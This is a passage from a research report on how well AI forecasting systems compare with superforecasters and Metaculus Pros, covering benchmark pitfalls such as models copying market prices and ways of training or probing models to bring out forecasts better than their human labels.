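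In Karger and colleagues' first comparison, where lower scores are better, superforecasters scored 0.096 and the median public forecast scored 0.121. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 when given the market prices. The best score from a model not given them was 0.136.

By October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported an adjusted score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts, but their score changed because of the adjustment and because more questions had resolved. The public median had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year, so several models were now clearly better than an untrained crowd. A straight-line projection suggested that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

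Early claims of parity with superforecasters came from a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard. By April, three of them had slipped back as more questions resolved, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters.

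In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems on the tournament leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first model to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. These forecasts were made before the questions resolved, whereas several earlier claims of superhuman forecasting relied on backtests that later information may have contaminated.

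FRI tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time, so this result is no good reason to think they differ. But a high p-value doesn't establish that they are equal, because a small or noisy sample also tends to produce one. FRI acknowledged that many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and called the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

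Cassi's entry is also a system built from several language models. It breaks each question into parts, searches for current information, collects forecasts from the models and uses another model to combine them. Its score measures how well the whole system forecasts, and is much weaker evidence of what any one model had learned before the search.

### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus compares people and AI systems more directly, by having both forecast the same questions at about the same time. When Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, it projected that AI would outperform its general community of forecasters by April 2026 and its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their track records, by mid-2027.

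In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), ten Pros answered 99 of the questions in a tournament for bots, which are AI systems that submit forecasts automatically. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. The Pros had three days for each question, and the bots forecast in the last 90 minutes. The organizers then combined the ten Pros into one team and ten bots into another. They chose the bots by their performance on questions the Pros had not answered, so a bot could not join the team through luck on the 99 questions used to compare the teams.

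For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(b / h)

where b is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and h is the probability that the human Pros gave to it. If the Pros gave the outcome 0.80, the bots score −20.8 by giving it 0.65 and −1.3 by giving it 0.79.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
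| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero (p = 0.935) |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December. The Pros have led in every season, but their last two leads are too small to distinguish from luck. The bots caught up mainly between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026, well before the projected date.

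Individual Pros did better against individual bots. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In the summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten. But this comparison favours the Pros, because they could see and discuss one another's forecasts, while each bot worked alone. Combining forecasts may therefore have helped the bots more than the Pros. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In the summer, all 274 bots together scored −12.08.

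The seasonal Metaculus Cup is an open contest, and in September 2026 an AI won it for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times, AI systems also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

A Cup win is weaker evidence than the Pro comparison because the entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. The scoring also rewarded those who were closest to the truth for longest, which favors software that can update its forecasts day and night. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by the forecaster Robert de Neufville, calls such contests "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head competitions. De Neufville has been working with Preseen, a company that enters AI systems in these contests, so he had no obvious motive to play down the systems'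 success.

### A human baseline from July 2024

ForecastBench compares systems that developers keep improving with people who made their forecasts once, in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) criticizes the age of the superforecasters' forecasts. It adds that they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how superforecasters normally work. The complaint about working alone is overstated, since they spent roughly half of the nine-day round in a group stage. But they could not revise their forecasts after the round closed, so on questions about the following year they could not take later news into account.

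The age of the baseline matters because newer systems, such as GPT-4.5, have answered none of the questions the superforecasters answered. On market questions, the adjustment therefore compares how far each side beat the market, assuming the market was about equally hard to beat in 2024 and 2026. On dataset questions, the comparison depends on a chain of older models. FRI warned that this extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

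The published numbers can also mislead readers about who has improved. Since March 2026, FRI has reported a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always answering 0.5 gives 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. In April, Good Judgment reported that superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the highest-scoring AI scored 75.8. In August, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, traced the superforecasters' 4.7-point fall to a rise in the constant that FRI adds to adjusted scores, which happened as the pool of questions became harder. The superforecasters' forecasts and their margin over the market had not changed.

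Good Judgment also objects to the questions. FRI said that market questions often require judgment about novel events, but its examples included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can answer both largely from past statistics. A model's lead on such questions would be weak evidence that it could judge an unfamiliar political crisis.

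FRI announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results appeared to be public by early December. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), written after conversations with people at FRI, states that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. It cites ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup, so it is not independent evidence. The Metaculus contests with Pros are a better answer to Good Judgment, because the Pros forecast at the same time as the bots and the results were close.

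### When the forecaster has seen the price

A model given market prices in its prompt may largely repeat them. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference between its forecast and the price was half a percentage point.

Comparing a model with the market is circular if the model copies the market's price. Prices also make the comparison with superforecasters less informative, because the superforecasters saw them too. Dominus quotes one who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." If the model and the superforecasters both start from the market price and make small changes, their scores will be close, and parity is easier to reach.

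FRI ran ForecastBench's baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price. Dominus calculated that their median Brier Index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 0.5. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The low score without prices may partly reflect missing information rather than poor judgment, since the baseline models had no access to news.

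An AI system can also copy the market when nobody puts a price in the prompt. According to Good Judgment's summary of a Financial Times test, an AI system predicted the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market, but in its explanation for one meeting it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment contrasts this with September 2025, when superforecasters were certain of a rate cut while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but the example proves little, because at a price of 0.92 the market's Brier score would have been only 0.0064 worse than theirs.

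Dominus examined whether any ForecastBench entries had improved on the market price. The analysis covered 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions as of 11 August 2026. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the price. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

The correction is necessary because some of the hundreds of entries will look good by luck. Dominus estimated that 90 of the entries might be neither better nor worse than the market. Chance would make about two of those 90 look significantly better, and two did. The average Brier score was 0.0220 lower than the market's for Cassi (p = 0.004) and 0.0173 lower for the superforecaster median (p = 0.017). For a single entry to stand out among 527 tests, its p-value would have to be about 0.0001 or lower.

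Dominus argues that it is still fair to consider these two results without the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. The argument is more convincing for the superforecasters, whom Karger and colleagues had chosen as a human standard before anyone had a score. FRI singled out Cassi's system because it already ranked first on market questions, and Dominus's test probably includes many of the same questions. The p-value of 0.004 therefore likely makes Cassi's advantage look more certain than it is.

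The test was also stricter than Dominus's summary suggests. Dominus describes the entries as losing to the price they were shown, but ForecastBench's adjusted scores use the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 on 3,175 resolved questions, compared with 0.0843 for the older one. By Dominus's count, 69 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored better than they would have by copying the older price. Some of those leads may be luck, but it would be wrong to conclude that almost nobody improved on the information they received.

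### Scoring only the improvement

Dominus proposes that FRI publish the score a forecaster would get by copying the price, so that readers can see who has added anything to it. Everyone would still receive the same price. If m is the price, f is the forecast and o is the outcome, the improvement is

(m − o)² − (f − o)²

The score is the price's squared error minus the forecaster's, so a forecaster who copies the price always scores zero. If the price is 0.36 and a forecaster says 0.25, the forecaster gains 0.067 if the event doesn't happen and loses 0.153 if it does. The forecaster can't affect the price's error, so reporting one's true probability is still the best strategy.

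If the best available probability is p, the expected improvement is

(m − p)² − (f − p)²

The most that anyone can expect to gain is therefore (m − p)², the part of the market's expected score that comes from mispricing. This is 0.012 if the price is 0.36 and the best probability is 0.25, but only 0.0004 if the price is 0.03 and the best probability is 0.01. Dominus found that half of the market questions had prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1. There is usually little to gain on those, so researchers need many questions to detect skill.

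A forecaster can also score worse than the price and still have useful information. Halawi and colleagues' system scored 0.179 alone, worse than the crowd's 0.149, but averaging its forecasts with the crowd's gave 0.146, slightly better than the crowd alone. Researchers should therefore also test whether combining a model's forecast with the price improves on the price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed preprint from the company Vaticinus Research, reports that frontier models' forecasts added almost nothing to the price across 25 ForecastBench rounds, while superforecasters' forecasts added much more. The superforecasters' result comes from a single round.

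Showing the model the price is a particular problem for elicitation tests because it encourages copying, as putting the weak supervisor's opinion in every prompt did in Burns and colleagues' work. To test whether a method brings out the model's own judgment, researchers should withhold the price and use it only for scoring. They can show the price in a separate run to test whether the model can improve on it.

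### Conditions for a fair comparison

People and models should have the same information. A model that can search the web may find a price for the same event on another prediction market, even if the human forecasts are hidden from it. Researchers can either give both sides the same fixed set of documents or give both the price. If they allow open search, they should at least record which forecasts the model found.

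The forecasts being compared should also have the same date. In Dominus's data, the newer market price beat the older one by 0.0076, while Cassi's margin over the market was 0.0047 larger than the superforecasters'. If Cassi's system looked up current prices and the superforecasters relied on older ones, the difference in dates could account for Cassi's entire lead over them. There is no public record of whether that happened.

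A test should combine the same number of human and AI forecasts, or any difference in accuracy may come from averaging. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post objected that it compared a single model's forecast with the median of a group of superforecasters. AI can also have the advantage, since the strongest AI entries now combine many forecasts, while some superforecaster medians come from three people. Researchers can compare one person with one run of a model, and a team of people with an AI team of the same size. Either both teams should discuss the questions or neither should.

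Research speed is the hardest difference to remove between human and AI forecasters. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. De Neufville considers this capacity for research AI's main advantage. He thinks AI's judgment is generally worse than people's, but that judgment matters less in forecasting than he once believed.

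To separate finding evidence from judging it, researchers could run the comparison twice, once with open search and once where everyone gets the same documents and people have enough time to read them. A model that wins only with open search can find and process more evidence than people can. That is useful to anyone who buys forecasts, but people can check a fact that the model found in an election report. If the model wins when everyone has the same documents, it has either drawn a better conclusion from them or used background knowledge that the human forecasters lacked. This is much closer to the judgment that elicitation methods are supposed to bring out.

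## Training on human forecasts: when a model can surpass its labels

Researchers can test whether human labels bring out better-than-human judgment by repeating Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiment with forecasts. People take the place of the weak supervisor, and later events supply the answers. The experiment would run as follows:

1. The researchers fix one version of a model and collect questions that opened after its training cutoff and have since resolved. For each question, they save a human forecast and the documents that people could read on the day they made it.
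2. They train one copy of the model, the student, to predict the human forecast from the question and the documents. This copy never receives an outcome.
3. They train another copy on the same questions and documents, with the realized outcomes as labels. Its score will be the ceiling.
4. They leave a third copy untrained and prompt it for probabilities, as a baseline.
5. They choose new questions about events that come after every date in the training material. All three copies and the human forecasters answer them on the same day, from the same documents.
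6. Once the questions resolve, the researchers score all the forecasts.

Human forecasts used as labels can contain news as well as judgment. If a crowd gave a candidate a 97% chance in late October, a model trained on that forecast also picks up roughly how the race stood then, which is information the untrained copy may lack. The researchers can remove most of this advantage by giving every copy the same summary of the news up to the test date. They also have to check for leakage between related training and test questions.

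A model without access to news should be compared with human forecasts that date from its training cutoff. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares such models with prices on Manifold. It uses the last price on or before the model's training cutoff as its matched baseline, because the closing price also reflects what traders learned between the cutoff and the resolution.

Comparing the student with an untrained copy shows whether training improved its forecasts. Suppose people score 0.150 and the student scores 0.140, where lower is better. If the untrained copy also scores 0.140, training on the labels added nothing, and prompting alone was enough to beat the people. If the untrained copy scores 0.170, training improved the model by 0.030 and made it more accurate than the people who wrote the labels.

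### The performance gap in Brier scores

Suppose the ceiling in this example is 0.130. The student has then covered half the distance between the human score and the ceiling:

PGR = (0.150 − 0.140) / (0.150 − 0.130) = 0.5

Part of each score is irreducible uncertainty, the error that no available information could remove. Researchers rarely know how large it is, but it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, so it cancels when they subtract one score from another. If it were 0.110, the scores would break down like this:

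| Forecaster | Brier score | Irreducible uncertainty | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.150 | 0.110 | 0.040 |
| Student | 0.140 | 0.110 | 0.030 |
| Ceiling | 0.130 | 0.110 | 0.020 |

The excess losses give the same PGR, because (0.040 − 0.030) / (0.040 − 0.020) is also 0.5. The percentage improvement does change, since the student's Brier score is 7% lower than the human one but its excess loss is 25% lower. A percentage improvement in Brier score therefore depends on how predictable the questions were.

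The irreducible part cancels exactly only in expected scores. In a real test, luck affects the three forecasters differently, enough to matter when their scores differ by only 0.010 or 0.020.

### Averaging out the labellers' mistakes

To see how much a student can gain just by averaging out random errors, write each label as a sum of three parts:

label = p + b + e

Here p is the best probability given the evidence, b is a systematic bias that forecasters share on questions of that kind, and e is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The label's expected excess loss is b² + s².

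Training with squared loss penalizes the student by the squared difference between its forecast and the label. The student minimizes this penalty by giving the average label for questions that look alike to it, which is p + b. The random errors average out over many questions. The bias is present in every label, so the student learns it, and its excess loss is b². If the ceiling reaches p exactly, then

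PGR = s² / (b² + s²)

Suppose the bias is 0.05 and the noise is 0.15. For an event whose best probability is 0.60, people's forecasts will scatter around 0.65, mostly between 0.50 and 0.80. The labels' excess loss is 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 0.025, and the student's is 0.0025. The PGR is 0.9, although the student has only learned to answer 0.65. A researcher could have got the same number by asking many people and taking the average. (Random errors can't be symmetric close to 0 or 1, so the formula is only approximate there.)

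The control for this is to train the student on an aggregate of many forecasters and compare it with the same kind of aggregate. If m people make independent errors, averaging their forecasts reduces the random part of the excess loss from s² to s²/m and leaves the bias unchanged. With the same bias and noise as before, the results would be:

| Forecasters per label | Labels' excess loss | Student's excess loss | PGR |
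|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0250 | 0.0025 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.0034 | 0.0025 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.0027 | 0.0025 | 0.08 |

Even with nine forecasters per question, averaging alone produces a PGR of 0.5, the same as in the first example. Researchers should therefore credit a student trained on single forecasts with better-than-human judgment only if it also beats an aggregate of many human forecasts.

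In practice, people's errors are not fully independent. A misleading poll might fool nearly everyone about one election, and adding more forecasters would not correct the mistake. A student might still avoid it, because it learned how people usually judge elections and could not predict this particular error. It would then beat even a very large crowd and improve on the best human forecasts, though it may have done so by applying people's usual judgment more consistently than they did.

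Correcting a bias would be better evidence of elicitation. Researchers could test this by adding a bias to the labels, for example by raising every human label about court cases by 0.10 and leaving the others unchanged. If the student's forecasts on new court cases are also about 0.10 too high, it has learned to imitate the labels. If they stay close to the observed frequencies, the student is relying on something other than the labels. The test is most useful for methods designed to resist imitation, such as Burns and colleagues' confidence-rewarding objective, because plain training should reproduce the added bias.

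### Market prices and outcomes as labels

Market prices are convenient labels because trading has already combined many people's opinions. However, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, argue that a model trained only on market predictions will have difficulty surpassing them. This is a position paper, and they did not train a model to test the claim. The claim does fit the derivation above, because the price in a busy market should contain little random error for a student to average out. A thinly traded market leaves more room for improvement, but beating its price would be weaker evidence of forecasting skill.

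Lee and colleagues analyze the choice of label with an example from December 2023. The question is whether SpaceX will launch a spacecraft and return it from orbit by June 2024. In February, news will arrive of an initial test. Let π be the probability that the test succeeds, β the probability of final success if it does, and α the probability of final success if it fails. In December, the right forecast is

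(1 − π)α + πβ

If π is 0.6, β is 0.9 and α is 0.3, this comes to 0.66. A developer could try to teach a model this forecast with any of three labels: the December market price, which should be near 0.66; the February price, which should be near 0.9 or 0.3, depending on the test; or the outcome, which will be 1 or 0.

Lee and colleagues simulated many similar events and averaged each kind of label to see which average came closest to the right forecast. The December price varied least but had the most bias, while outcomes varied most and had the least bias. The December price was therefore the best label when there were few similar events, and outcomes were best when there were many. The February price was sometimes better than both, particularly when traders were poor at predicting the test result. The more biased the market was, the fewer events it took for outcomes to become the better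 label.

If the best probability is 0.60, the average of N outcomes has an expected squared error of 0.24/N. With the bias and noise from the earlier example, the average of N single human forecasts has an expected squared error of 0.0025 + 0.0225/N. Outcomes therefore become the better label after 87 events, or after 22 if the bias doubles to 0.10. These figures assume identical events. A real model has to learn from questions that only partly resemble one another, so it would probably need many more.

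An outcome is a correct answer but a very noisy guide to the probability the model should have given. With too few training questions, the copy trained on outcomes (the ceiling) may therefore do worse than the student. If people score 0.150, the student 0.140 and the ceiling 0.145, the PGR is 2, which makes no sense as a share of what the model could do. Researchers should keep adding outcomes until the ceiling stops improving, even if the student gets fewer labels.

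Lee and colleagues recommend combining market prices with outcomes to build the best forecaster. They describe how Halawi and colleagues did this when selecting training examples. If the market price put an event at 60% and the event happened, any model forecast between 60% and 75% counted as correct. An elicitation test can't combine them this way, because the student must not see outcomes.

### Existing experiments with human labels

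No published study seems to have trained a model on human forecasts alone and then scored it on later outcomes, although a search could have missed one. The nearest example is a University of Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026), which trained small Qwen models on the current prices of Polymarket's 512 busiest yes-or-no markets. Each model received a question and a short news summary. The training method, GRPO, has a model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that earn more than the group's average reward. Answers closer to the market price earned a higher reward.

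On the last 128 questions, which the models had not seen before answering, the smallest model's score improved from −1.66 to −0.42 (higher is better). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored −0.62. Levy later found the market price, or a figure close to it, in eight of the project's 1,024 summaries, too few to explain the difference.

However, these scores measure agreement with the market price. A model that forecast better than the market would have scored worse than one that copied it, so the experiment can't show whether any model surpassed its labels. Many of the markets will have resolved since. Scoring the saved forecasts and the same-day prices against the outcomes would supply much of the missing evidence. Calculating a PGR would also require training a copy of the model on outcomes.

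Levy chose prices because training on outcomes had worked badly. In a preliminary test with arithmetic problems, a model rewarded for the correct answer got about 75% right. Levy then treated each answer as a probability and replaced it with a random draw of 0 or 100, to imitate how a forecasting question resolves. The model got about 65% right with these labels, slightly less than the roughly 67.5% it got when rewarded only for using the right format. On real questions, models trained on outcomes ended up answering 50% to everything.

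These failures probably result more from the set-up than from training on outcomes in general. In a note added in October 2026, Levy wrote that researchers had since found that removing the GRPO step that divides rewards by their spread within each group improves calibration. Levy had not removed it and considered the outcome results weaker for that reason. Other projects have trained successfully on outcomes without that step.

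In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to predict whether announced company mergers would end well for the target's shareholders. They scored the model on later outcomes, but its training labels combined outcomes with human forecasts, taken from the probability implied by the target's share price. For a newly announced deal, the market probability had a weight of 30% and the outcome 70%. If the market implied a 10% chance of a bad ending and the deal then ended badly, the label was a 0.73 probability of a bad ending. The market's weight fell to zero as the deal approached its resolution.

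The test covered 404 deals announced after the training period. The trained model scored 0.151 on a version of the Brier score, compared with 0.201 for untrained GPT-4o given the same documents and 0.199 for the market probability after a statistical correction. Leaving the market probability out of the training labels worsened the model's score to 0.181, which supports Lee and colleagues' advice to combine prices with outcomes.

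The model's margin over the market might be smaller on an ordinary Brier score. The version used here gives good and bad endings equal total weight, although only about one deal in seven ended badly, so it rewards forecasters for exaggerating the risk. The researchers had also shown the model unsuccessful deals more often during training. Because the model learned from outcomes, the experiment can't show what human labels alone would have achieved.

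### How much outcome training improves a model

Researchers have much more evidence about the ceiling, because several groups have trained models on outcomes. *Future-as-Label* used 5,120 yes-or-no questions that software had generated from news articles. A separate language model with access to later news determined the outcomes. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO, using the logarithmic score as the reward, on forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025. They then tested it on forecasts from February 2025 onwards.

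In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had two smaller models each forecast 9,800 resolved Polymarket questions twice, with written reasoning. They then trained each model to prefer whichever of its two answers was closer to the outcome. For example, if the event didn't happen, an answer of 4% ranked above one of 8%. The test questions resolved at least ten days after the last training question.

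| Study | Model | Test questions | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| *Future-as-Label* | Qwen3-32B | 500 generated from news | 0.243 | 0.198 |
| Turtel and colleagues | Phi-4 14B | 2,300 from Polymarket | 0.221 | 0.200 |
| Turtel and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 14B | 2,300 from Polymarket | 0.212 | 0.197 |

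In *Future-as-Label*, the trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, which is about seven times as large and scored 0.211 on the Metaculus questions. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model barely helped, so the improvement from training did not come from averaging out random variation in the model's answers.

Yes-or-no questions are a crude training signal, because a model with bad reasoning can still guess the right answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore used open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. Language models wrote the questions from about 248,000 news articles and then filtered them, leaving 52,183 in a dataset called OpenForesight. *Curating the Future*, the 2026 conference version of the work, reports that training on the unfiltered questions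 made models worse.

The model gives one answer and a probability q that it is right. Its score is

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

Higher scores are better. A correct answer with 30% confidence earns 0.51, and a wrong one loses 0.09. The researchers found that training on this score alone made the model too cautious. It answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, on about 40% of questions. Adding a reward for each correct answer reduced that share to about 4%.

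OpenForecaster-8B is Qwen3-8B trained with the combined reward on OpenForesight and about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Its test set was 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, drawn from news outlets that were not in the training data. It scored better than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times as large, and named the right answer more often than Qwen3-235B, although some other large models were more accurate.

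Outcome training also works on larger models and when training has to wait for events to resolve. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post with the forecasting company Mantic, reports that GPT-OSS-120B did marginally better than frontier models after training on around 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Instead of relying only on backtests, the software in *FutureWorld* (2026) stores each forecast, waits for the real outcome and then uses it to update the model. Three open-source systems became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds.

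Most of these comparisons are with other AI models. *Future-as-Label* gives no human score, so its result can't show a gap between people and the ceiling for a student to recover. Market prices can be hard to beat even for models trained on outcomes. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) reports that none of its models, which learned to predict outcomes from trading histories, beat the latest market price on Brier score or logarithmic score. Those models saw trading data and basic facts about each market but no news, so a language model might do better. Researchers would need to confirm that it does before starting a months-long weak-label experiment.

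### Judgment, base rates and calibration

Outcome training may raise the ceiling on a model's performance by teaching it something new, such as how often questions in the dataset resolve Yes (the base rate) or that it should be less confident. Either can improve its Brier score substantially without improving its judgment of any particular event.

*Future-as-Label* illustrates the problem. On both test sets, the untrained model scored close to 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. After training, it scored 0.179 on the Metaculus questions. If 23% of those questions resolved Yes, a forecaster who answered 23% every time would score about the same. The researchers compared their model with other models but not with a constant forecast, so their results don't rule out the possibility that it learned only how often questions resolve Yes. It probably learned more, since it was trained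 on questions written by software and also did well on questions written by people, but the size of the improvement is weak evidence of better judgment.

As a better control, Turtel and colleagues trained second copies of their models on the same material but ranked each pair of answers at random. These copies scored 0.214 and 0.212, compared with 0.200 and 0.197 for the copies trained on real outcomes, so the outcomes made a difference beyond exposure to the news summaries. But random rankings also remove information about the base rate. If most training questions resolved No, the real rankings would usually have favoured the lower probability, and the models could have learned to answer lower.

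After training on outcomes, DeepSeek-R1 14B's share of excellent forecasts, those scoring below 0.05, rose from 23% to 33%, while its share of very bad ones, scoring above 0.5, rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. Its forecasts became more confident, and the added confidence was usually justified. These changes are compatible with either explanation: the model might have become better at recognizing which events were unlikely, or it might have learned that most events on Polymarket don't happen.

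Researchers could separate these explanations by shuffling the outcomes among the training questions. A model trained on shuffled outcomes could still learn the base rate, but not which kinds of event tend to happen. The difference in score between this model and one trained on the correct outcomes would measure how much the second model learned from the outcomes about individual events. Researchers could shuffle within each topic to allow for different base rates in sport and politics.

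Base rates are much less useful on open-ended questions, such as who will become prime minister, because a model can't answer No every time. This makes OpenForesight better evidence of judgment. In a smaller experiment with 20,000 training questions, free-form training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on open-ended questions from 19.3% to 22.4%. Some of that increase could come from the model guessing more often, which the reward encourages.

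Chandak and colleagues also found that the benefits of training depended on the question format. Training only on open-ended questions did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, and training only on yes-or-no questions barely changed the score on open-ended ones. If outcome training mainly brought out a general ability to judge events, training on either format should have helped with both. The model seems to have learned, at least in part, how to answer a particular kind of question.

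Training on OpenForesight also made the model's stated confidence more accurate on standard tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning. News about 2024 can't have taught it much chemistry, so it probably became better at reporting how likely it was to be right. This is a form of elicitation, but it improves the reported confidence rather than the prediction itself. The evidence that the model's forecasts became more coherent is weaker. The paper's main text gives reductions of 44% and 19% on two measures of inconsistency, while the appendix gives 15% and 4%. The appendix also shows that the model became worse at giving consistent probabilities to an event and its opposite.

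The merger study comes closest to separating judgment from calibration. Jajal and colleagues divided each score into an error from miscalibrated probabilities and an error from failing to separate the riskier deals from the safer ones. Lower is better for both:

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Separation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market, corrected | 0.016 | 0.183 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 0.089 | 0.111 | 0.201 |
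| GPT-4o, trained | 0.039 | 0.112 | 0.151 |

Before this training, GPT-4o separated risky deals from safe ones better than the market did, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that its overall score was slightly worse. Training corrected much of the miscalibration and left the separation unchanged. This suggests that training taught the model to turn an existing ability to identify risky deals into usable probabilities, as successful elicitation should.

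The researchers caution that they sorted forecasts into only ten groups to calculate these errors, so they could have missed finer improvements in separation. They also note that correcting untrained GPT-4o's probabilities with a standard statistical method improved the score only to 0.186, so training must have done more than rescale the model's answers.

A weak-label experiment should therefore report calibration and separation for the people, the student and the ceiling. It should also include the human forecasts after a simple correction based on the training outcomes. In the first example, people scored 0.150, the student 0.140 and the ceiling 0.130. Suppose the correction improves the human score to 0.138. Then miscalibration accounts for 0.012 of the 0.020 gap between people and the ceiling, and better judgment can account for at most the remaining 0.008. The student's PGR would still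 be 0.5, but its forecasts would be slightly worse than the corrected human forecasts.

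## Reading forecasts from a model's internal states and from its own consistency

If a model forecasts better after training, the improvement may come from the training examples rather than from anything the model already represented. A probe leaves the model unchanged and reads the forecast from its activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a question. Activations may contain information that the model's answers leave out. According to *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Gekhman and colleagues found that models often represent more correct facts than they state, and can rank the right answer highest internally while systematically failing to give it. Researchers have used probes to study forecasts much less than facts.

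### Supervised probes on resolved questions

A linear probe turns a list of activations, h, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The researcher fits the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples. If the labels are outcomes, the usual training loss is the logarithmic score.

A probe can estimate the probability that an event will happen or that the model's answer is right. On a yes-or-no question, either estimate gives a forecast. If the model answers No and the probe gives that answer a 70% chance of being right, the forecast is a 30% chance that the event will happen. On an open-ended question, a probe that estimates whether the model's answer is right can correct the model's confidence, but it can't supply the right answer if the model's is wrong.

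*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the only published test of probes on resolved forecasting questions. The researchers used EF-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that the company Eternis had trained to forecast. EF-8B answered open-ended questions from the OpenForesight training set, and a language model judged each answer against the outcome. The researchers then trained probes to predict these verdicts from EF-8B's activations. They also trained probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

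They compared each probe with the confidence the model stated in words. Separation (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

| Model | Separation: probe | Separation: stated | Calibration error: probe | Calibration error: stated |
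|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF-8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

For EF-8B, the probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. EF-8B was right 70% of the time when its stated confidence was 0.93, and 44% of the time when it was 0.75. A simple correction fitted to earlier outcomes might have fixed this overconfidence without access to the activations. The researchers didn't report such a correction for forecasts, but they tried one on mathematics problems with another model trained from Qwen3-8B. The corrected confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

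The results from the two GLM models are better evidence that activations contain information missing from the stated confidence. However, the probes had access to the models' reasoning, which sometimes included a draft answer or a probability. When the researchers excluded those cases, the probe's lead in separation was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% confidence interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

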